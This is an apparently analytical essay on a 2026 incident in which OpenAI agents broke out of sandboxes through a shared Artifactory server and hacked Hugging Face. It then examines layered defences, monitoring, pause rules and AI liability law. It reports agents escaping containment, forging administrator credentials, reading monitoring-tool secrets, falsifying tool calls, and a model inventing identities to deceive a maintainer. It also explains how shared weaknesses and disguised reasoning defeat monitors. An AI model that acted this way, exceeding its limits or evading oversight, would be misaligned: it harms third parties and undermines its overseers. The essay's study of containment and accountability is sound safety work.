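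Short-lived credentials are passwords or keys that expire after minutes or hours, so a leaked one soon becomes useless. The 14 Hugging Face logins that agents found in a public dataset on 10 July still worked, but they probably would not have if they had expired within a day of being issued. A long task fails if the agent cannot renew its credential, so the company has to run a service that keeps issuing new ones. That service is worth attacking, because expiry offers little protection against an intruder who can issue new credentials. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its credentials and made themselves an administrator's credential with it.

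### How layers multiply, and how they fail together

Any of these protections can fail, so security engineers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a firewall and a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

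Now suppose a single weakness also defeats all three layers one time in a thousand. The combined risk becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001001, which is roughly a thousand times higher than before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared weakness. A fourth layer would hardly reduce it if the same weakness defeated that layer too, but making the shared weakness half as likely would nearly halve the risk. Engineers with limited time should therefore usually look for what the existing layers have in common before building another one.

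In July, a single server, Artifactory, linked every sandbox to the internet. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox and took control of the virtual machine it was running on. It then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but they did not cover the route through Artifactory, and the agent got out that way.

Shared logins cause similar trouble. OpenAI had deliberately given many research jobs the same Artifactory login, so once one agent learned how to use it to gain administrator rights, any other agent with the login could do the same. Shared logins also make it harder to tell from the records which agent did what, and staff cannot cancel one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

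Even monitoring can share a weakness with the systems it protects. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the tool.

Layers that share no components can also fail together, because the same skill may help an agent get past all of them. Suppose there are three layers, and one agent in ten is good enough to beat each layer 10% of the time, while the others never succeed. Each layer still fails 1% of the time on average, but all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for independent layers. A more capable model could raise every layer's failure rate at once. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers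 think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### Noticing an escape and having someone to stop it

Monitoring can detect that an agent is somewhere it shouldn't be even if nobody knew in advance how it would get out. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

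This is mostly right, but OpenAI's general security tools did raise an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff let the test continue. An alert helps little unless someone has the authority to act on it and knows when to.

In August OpenAI committed to changes on both points and to stronger barriers. It removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. High-risk work now runs behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop agents or compromised services from changing their own network limits. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an intruder touches them. Tripwires can detect intruders with little effort because a legitimate program has little reason to touch a decoy.

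The most expensive change is to monitoring. Automated systems now examine agents' actions, their written reasoning and signals from inside the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

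OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack, and it may do worse on new kinds of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being accurate, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found it is not always so. A model that learned to disguise its reasoning could weaken every monitor that relies on it, so OpenAI's checks on actions and internal signals are an important, partly separate layer.

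OpenAI now responds to alerts according to their severity. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most serious alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI has also promised rules on who can stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

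On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a machine outside their container and created a new administrator account. If the new rule had been in force and staff had received the alert as a severe one, they would have had to clear it or pause the runs by about 12:35.

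Even a one-hour delay before a pause can be too long. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted the company's production credentials on their message board within 29 minutes. They did not run their own commands on its servers until 16:07. A pause an hour after the upload would have come too late to protect those credentials, but would probably have prevented most of what followed.

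OpenAI has since reduced the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system breaks down, so a fault can interrupt harmless work but cannot leave agents running with no way to stop them. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and training stops automatically, without a decision by staff, if monitors detect that a model has got online.

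### Stopping or continuing by default

The 30-minute rule stops work by default, so anyone who wants to continue must show that it is safe. Without the rule, anyone who wanted to stop the work would have to show that it was dangerous. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in the first hour.

The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm. It might not have stopped the test on 27 June. Staff had traced that alert to a hacking exercise and could have called it false for that reason, even though the agents were probing machines unrelated to their task. It would be more useful for staff to check whether the agents have stayed within their limits, because agents can exceed them even when the test as a whole has an innocent explanation.

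Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on weaker evidence. It did so on Thursday 23 July, the day it began reviewing past tests, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because its staff knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed since April. But Anthropic's response shows that a large developer can halt testing before it has confirmed an incident.

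Outsiders may not hear about such decisions for weeks. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents.

Stopping by default is worthwhile only if false alarms are cheap enough. Suppose a pause costs $10,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an intrusion that nobody stops costs $2 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10,000/2,000,000, or 0.5%, so the developer should accept up to 199 false alarms for every real one. These figures are invented, and the cost of an intrusion is especially hard to guess, but they illustrate why a developer should often pause even when the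 alarm is probably false.

People get tired of false alarms. If a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff face about 100 false alarms daily and may start to dismiss them too quickly. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed monitors' flags on flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

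Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on Astra, a model with much stronger hacking skills than GPT-5.6 Sol, may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. The interruption can itself do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving records between databases.

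The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how much work has to stop. Anthropic built a classifier for its hacking tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends that one task and alerts a person, so a false alarm loses only a single test run. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models was far more disruptive. Developers can therefore stop work more readily if they can halt one agent or one type of test without shutting down everything else. OpenAI is building tools to do this.

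### Rules for restarting

Restart rules guard against resuming work after engineers have repaired one flaw but before they understand how the agents came to use it. OpenAI did this when it resumed its tests on 7 July. It was more careful after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which types of work could resume. Safety and alignment research moved to the new, more secure environments first. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

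Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection in its hacking tests, the configuration of the test environment. It restarted internal tests after adding the classifier and moving high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside evaluators had to accept a set of conditions:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and somebody checks this before every evaluation.
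- The model first tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The prompt gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims that the internet is unavailable.
- A monitor that knows what the test permits watches each run and ends it if the model goes further.

The condition about wording comes from the July incidents, in which Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

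The supervised escape attempt is the closest of these to a test for unknown flaws. A failed attempt is encouraging, but like any clean test result, it doesn't rule out flaws, and the next model may succeed. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, though some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or install a better classifier.

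OpenAI had further problems after its careful restart. Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?* on 28 September that the company had paused training a second time, after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. The second pause suggests that OpenAI's barriers were still inadequate, but also that the company had become more willing to stop training.

### Tests that need an open door

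Researchers who want to know what an attacker could do with a model have a good reason to object to strict isolation. Real attackers can use the internet to download tools, read about a target and write to the people who work there. A test without internet access may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the model, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

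AISI gave this reason for testing models with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

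A sealed sandbox would have prevented this, but it would also have kept AISI from discovering that the model would deceive real people without being told to. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he had a reservation about monitoring. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider the risks of open access quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security tool flagged traffic through an anonymity network. It then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have caught the behaviour days earlier while still allowing AISI to make its discovery.

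AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer controls that it hopes will keep the tests realistic. Anthropic allows exceptions to its ban if evaluators can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits. Both approaches replace some isolation with detection, so they can work only as well as the monitors do.

A simulation is safer because the model cannot reach anything real. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but the result cannot fully replace a test under real conditions, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it.

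Developers can also learn from cautious use. In July, OpenAI described giving a few staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. This method exposes real systems to some risk, but limiting the number of users and monitoring them closely reduces the damage a misbehaving model can do.

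### Keeping a model back

A developer can also delay a release or restrict who gets the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly because early evidence suggested the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. By 1 September the company had concluded Astra could do this with the right tools. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and then to more people doing defensive work.

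Restricting access to a model that can find software flaws keeps a powerful tool away from criminals and gives defenders time to repair their software. But some defenders, such as maintainers of small open-source projects, may also have to wait for a model that could find the flaws in their code. The protection ends if another developer releases a similar model.

By November some staff at the leading companies doubted that delay would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people in these debates wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted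 safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. The July attack strongly supports both points, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and the misuse of Artifactory had begun in training. Staff may also give an internal model access to systems that customers can't reach, such as source code and research servers, often with fewer safeguards than a public product has.

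Internal use does have advantages. The developer knows where every copy is running and can shut them all down, as OpenAI tried to do with its research model, and outsiders cannot direct the model at a target. But a company gets these benefits only if it contains and monitors the model at least as strictly as it would a released one. Keeping a model internal mainly prevents misuse by outsiders, and does much less to stop an agent from breaking into a system on its own.

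Stopping training would deal with both dangers, at least from that company's future models. It would also prevent those models from doing useful work, such as finding and repairing flaws in other people's software. Competitors might carry on regardless. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It favours a coordinated, industry-wide slowdown that outsiders could verify.

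## How much precaution is reasonable, and who bears the loss

Every precaution costs a developer something, whether extra computing power for monitoring or a model it never trains, so developers will leave some precautions out, and sometimes an outsider will suffer for it. The outsider can then try to recover the loss under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Security professionals judge a software maker largely by how it responds to a flaw, but a court hearing a negligence claim looks first at what the company did before the harm. A quick patch and a frank announcement may limit the damage, but the outsider still has a claim.

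### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The fact that nobody knew about a flaw is not by itself a defence for the developer, because courts usually ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

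The outcome can depend on how broadly the judges describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year later, a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about threw the liquid out and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but treated the eruption as a different kind of event, and the worker lost.

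OpenAI could not have foreseen which Artifactory flaw its agents would use. A claimant could much more easily argue that it should have foreseen agents getting onto the internet and breaking into somebody's computers, since its agents had already reached the internet in May and probed other machines in June. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That goes too far if it means OpenAI should have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves on a message board, but a claimant would not normally have to prove that. The leaders of incident response had missed the board's importance, but this would not help OpenAI much, because courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

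*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) points out that AI companies often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Lior's argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when each one is a surprise. Yao accepts this as grounds for saying that somebody owed a duty of care, but notes that it does not divide the blame among several parties. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship while he slept. Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to find the step at which it went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI both built and ran the agents in July, so at least dividing the blame is simpler in that case.

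Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by showing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

### The Hand formula

Reasonable care requires only the precautions that are worth their burden. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so B is best compared with the expected loss the precaution prevents, rather than with all of P × L.

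In an invented case, a developer could delay a test for a month to build a better sandbox, at a cost of $2 million. Without the delay, there is a 10% chance that agents will escape and cause $50 million in damage, an expected loss of $5 million. With it, the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss to $1 million. The delay prevents $4 million in expected loss and costs half that, so the developer owes the delay to the people it might harm.

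Real developers do not know these probabilities. Suppose the chance of an escape is either 20% or 0.5%, depending on how the new model behaves, and that the delay would remove four-fifths of the risk either way. The delay would prevent $8 million in expected loss if the model is dangerous but only $200,000 if it is not. If the developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the model is dangerous, the average is $2.15 million and the delay is just worth its cost. At one in five, the average is $1.76 million and the delay is not worth its cost. Few developers could produce evidence good enough to tell these two estimates apart.

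But the developer may be able to find out more. Suppose a further test, costing $200,000, would show whether the model is dangerous. If the chance that it is dangerous is one in five, going ahead without the test carries an expected loss of $2.2 million. Running the test first, and delaying only if the model proves dangerous, has an expected cost of $1.2 million, including the test and any delay. The test is therefore worth running, even though an automatic delay was not. No real test is this accurate, but the example shows why "we didn't know the probability" is a weak excuse for a company that could have investigated at little cost. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, including what it would have learned by investigating.

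Judges and juries rarely do this calculation. The formula is mainly useful for making people state what a precaution would have cost and achieved. It assumes that the company will pay for all the damage it causes. If a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected damage is $200 million, but the company expects to pay only $10 million because it cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it far too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

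### Tugs without radios

A company can also defend itself by showing that it followed industry custom. Hand considered this defense in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but Hand held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

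OpenAI's reply to California comes close to an argument from custom. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in this, since Anthropic's agents also broke into real systems, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied mainly on one layer of protection. But after *The T.J. Hooper*, if several companies used the same weak arrangement, that may only show that they were all careless. The argument may even hurt OpenAI, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable if every lab had identified it.

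The receivers were cheap and already on the market. Some of the protections missing in July, such as separate logins for each job, were just as ordinary. Monitoring the reasoning of thousands of agents is newer and costs more, so a court might not have expected it. California courts generally would not treat OpenAI's decision to add such monitoring in August as evidence that its earlier tests were negligent, because companies might be afraid to make safety improvements if those could be used against them.

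Another lawsuit, brought by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The nonprofits want the court to forbid the five from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems of 12 November 2026, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). Hetzscholdt thinks they have substantial evidence of real safety problems but a much harder case for this remedy, since a company can control a system it does not fully understand. In Hand's terms, the burden would include the benefits that better models might have brought other people, and neither side can reliably quantify the disaster that a ban might prevent.

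### A company that cut corners

People who agree on what happened in July still disagree about what kind of event it was, and their views lead to different rules. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) sees an ordinary failure by a company that cut corners. Klonick quotes two security specialists with similar views. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a massive control failure.

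Klonick mainly objects that OpenAI turned its apology into an advertisement by presenting its models as so capable that they fought their way out. Klonick fears that legislators who accept this account will focus on "kill switches" for overly powerful machines and neglect duller measures, such as outside audits of test environments, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to third parties.

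Much of what has come out since supports Klonick. People at OpenAI decided to share one login among many jobs, to let the test continue on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July. But Klonick wrote four weeks before the outside investigators reported, and the article's claim that someone "left the door open" is too simple, because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The phrase better describes Anthropic's tests, which were connected to the internet by mistake. Klonick may also underrate kill switches. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its runs five and a half hours after the alarm. A switch might have shortened that delay, but only if somebody had decided to use it.

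A company that says its model was unstoppable may impress investors, but the claim would be risky in court. A reasonable developer would have built stronger containment for a model as capable as the company describes.

### A normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation puts less weight on individual mistakes. Its essay applies Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not expect, and where trouble spreads faster than the operators can work out what is happening.

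Both features were present in July. Agents used a server for software packages as a message board and posted Hugging Face's credentials there within half an hour of uploading a malicious dataset. The two months of warnings fit Perrow's theory less well, because OpenAI's staff had far more time to understand the problem than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had only a few minutes. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that better management could have prevented even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, because a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier and the lesson never reached the operators. If people call an accident "normal" too quickly, they may stop looking for the decisions that led to it.

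Perrow concluded that society might redesign or give up some technologies. He compared technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how costly it would be to do without them. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons and restricted genetic engineering, but he was willing to tolerate and improve chemical plants and air travel. The Foundation for American Innovation is therefore unfair to Perrow when it argues that he overlooked the possibility that a society could decide that accidents cost less than rebuilding a technology from scratch.

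The disagreement is therefore over which of Perrow's groups AI agents belong in. Judged by the July attack, which injured nobody, they belong with the technologies that society can tolerate and improve. The essay treats minor, well-understood accidents as valuable because people can learn from them before a worse one happens. That is sensible advice after a minor accident, but it is a poor reason to expect the next one to be minor. People would also learn a great deal from an attack on a hospital or an electricity grid, but such an attack might be fatal.

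Perrow's theory also doesn't settle who should pay. If some accidents will happen no matter how careful a developer is, the victims of those accidents bear the whole loss under negligence law.

### Liability without fault

Courts impose strict liability for certain activities, so a person must pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts a tunnel must pay if flying rock breaks a window, because some danger remains however skilled the crew. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes the same rule for advanced AI. AI companies themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that their guardrails will always be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like.

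Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. Courts also usually exempt activities that most people engage in, which is one reason ordinary driving does not attract strict liability, and using AI is now very common. A narrower rule that covered only running highly capable hacking agents with their safeguards switched off would be easier to defend, because few organisations do this and those that do know why it is dangerous.

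The case for strict liability also weakens if Klonick is right. Courts apply strict liability to dangers that reasonable care cannot remove, and the more mistakes investigators find at OpenAI, the more likely it seems that reasonable care would have removed this one.

In the invented case of the delayed test, a careful developer spends $2 million on the delay under either negligence or strict liability, because the delay saves more than it costs. The remaining 2% chance of a $50 million loss is an expected loss of $1 million, which outsiders bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability. If the test is worth only $500,000 to the developer after paying for the delay, the developer would cancel it under strict liability but run it under negligence, even though the expected harm to others is twice the developer's gain.

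Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence liability partly because it takes better account of benefits to others. A test that reveals a dangerous ability might help governments, customers and rival developers prepare for it, but none of them pays the company that ran it. If the company has to pay for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit, it may run too few tests.

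The two rules also affect what developers try to learn about their models. *We should push for no fault liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that under a fault rule, a company that gathers evidence of danger may be helping the people who will sue it. A company that never looked might seem less to blame. Strict liability removes this advantage of ignorance, because the company pays regardless of what it knew. But it gives a company no reason to tell victims who have not noticed an intrusion. Services Australia learned of its break-in only because OpenAI wrote to it, and under strict liability such a letter would practically be an admission that the company owes money. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from both investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that governments also need to check safety before harm occurs.

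Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise between the two rules for harm that has already happened. When a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate wrong or a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. This would have suited Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI's internal discussions but could show that agents had broken in. Yao similarly proposes that if the company that controlled an agent's logs has failed to keep them, the court could assume the worst about what they contained.

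### Agents that wanted to succeed

These arguments all treat the attack as a containment failure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, focuses more on what the agents were trying to do. Alexander lists mitigating facts, including the missing guardrails and the possibly faulty test environment, but considers the attack a clear case of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. In his account, training a model to complete difficult tasks also teaches it to value success, sometimes above the limits people set. He does not think the agents' behavior is any less misaligned because they were only trying to pass their test, since he expected misalignment to look like that.

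If Alexander is right, a better sandbox would contain the agents without changing what they were trying to do. They would look for another way out, or behave the same way when a customer used them outside a sandbox.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, took a milder view in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). He thought the models had never departed from their assigned goal and saw no sign that they had tried to mislead anyone. He and Alexander mostly agree about what happened but differ over how alarming it is that a model would break into a company to complete its assignment. Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, and the outside investigators later found transcripts with falsified tool calls, so his point about deception now looks weaker. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that recent models cheat,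 lie and scheme at much higher rates than earlier ones.

Some later evidence supports Alexander. Forbidden probing increased during OpenAI's training, which fits his account of where such goals come from, and a model whose only goal was to do its task honestly would be unlikely to attack a company for hints about a scorer. But OpenAI's later results with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard instructions and with Astra suggest that developers can weaken this tendency.

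A court would not have to decide whether an agent has goals, just as the common law has long dealt with harm by animals without inquiring far into their minds. Traditionally, the owner of an ordinary dog was strictly liable for a bite only if the owner knew that dog was dangerous. Courts have not extended this rule to software, but the reasoning applies quite well. A developer that has seen its agents break through restrictions has evidence that they tend to do this, and it still has that evidence after fixing the restrictions. At the least, reasonable care would then include checking whether the tendency remains before running the same model again.

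### The European rules on defective products

The European Union has moved some way towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, but leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

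Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in normal use, or when the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence. The directive therefore already contains something like Ramakrishnan's compromise. The maker still owes the victim the full amount if an attacker exploited the defect.

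Makers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the defence is limited. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the old directive, held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what was usual in the maker's industry. Under the new directive, the relevant period continues for as long as the product remains under the maker's control, which may be years for software that the maker keeps updating. EU countries can also exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

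Suppose an email agent follows a planted instruction and deletes a family's photographs. Its maker could hardly claim that prompt injection was undiscoverable. That claim would be more plausible for an entirely new kind of attack, but it will become less so as AI gets better at finding flaws. If another company's model could have found the weakness in an afternoon, the maker will struggle to show that the knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover it.

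Hugging Face still could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Also, the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released before the new rules applied. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so a user whose agent sent a resignation letter could not recover the lost salary unless the episode had also caused damage of a kind it covers.

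### Licences and outsiders

Makers cannot use a contract to escape the directive, but where it does not apply, contracts protect them well. Many open-source licences offer the program "as is", with no promise that it works. Commercial licences often cap the maker's liability at roughly what the customer paid for the product in the past year. A customer who loses $1 million through a flaw in a $20,000 program may therefore recover no more than $20,000.

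Contract terms are only part of what protects software developers. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* describes a "liability wall" around developers, who are generally hard to sue because most tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) concerns harm in the physical world. The practice of forgiving flaws and judging makers by their response developed under this protection, with customers bearing most of the losses.

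There is a reasonable argument for letting customers bear some of these losses, because they can compare products, pay more for a better guarantee, keep backups or decide not to buy. Hugging Face had none of these options with OpenAI's tests, because it did not know they were taking place. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so a disclaimer in OpenAI's terms of service could not take away the rights of a stranger whom its agents attacked. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the two were not complete strangers, but a customer's account terms would not normally excuse a break-in.

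OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory under a licence, so any claim it made against JFrog would probably depend on that licence. Hugging Face was not a party to it, but would still have to show that JFrog owed it a duty of care and had been careless, and a flaw alone does not prove carelessness.

Hugging Face would face another difficulty even in a claim against OpenAI, because American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. Much of Hugging Face's loss was staff time and the cost of rebuilding machines, and lawyers could argue about whether a compromised server counts as damaged property. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model's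 behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as a break-in does. OpenAI could also point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. If a jury found Hugging Face 20% to blame for a $1 million loss, the company would recover $800,000.

The hacking laws require a guilty state of mind, which makes them a less natural route than they look. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, notes that the main federal statute requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, and suggests that negligence may fit better. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, is trying to get round this by alleging that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that people at OpenAI caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.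 Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

Hugging Face brought none of these three lawsuits, and none is designed to repay it. LASST and the four nonprofits want court orders that would change how companies develop AI. California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents that took part counted as a violation, or $44 million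 if each of the 17,600 recovered actions did.

California argues in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But unless OpenAI has compensated Hugging Face privately, the attacked company or its insurer has paid for most of the clean-up. Zick warns that insurers wrote their policies with human attackers in mind, and advises companies to check whether their own exclude attacks by AI. Insurers may also want evidence of particular containment controls before renewing policies for businesses that run agents.
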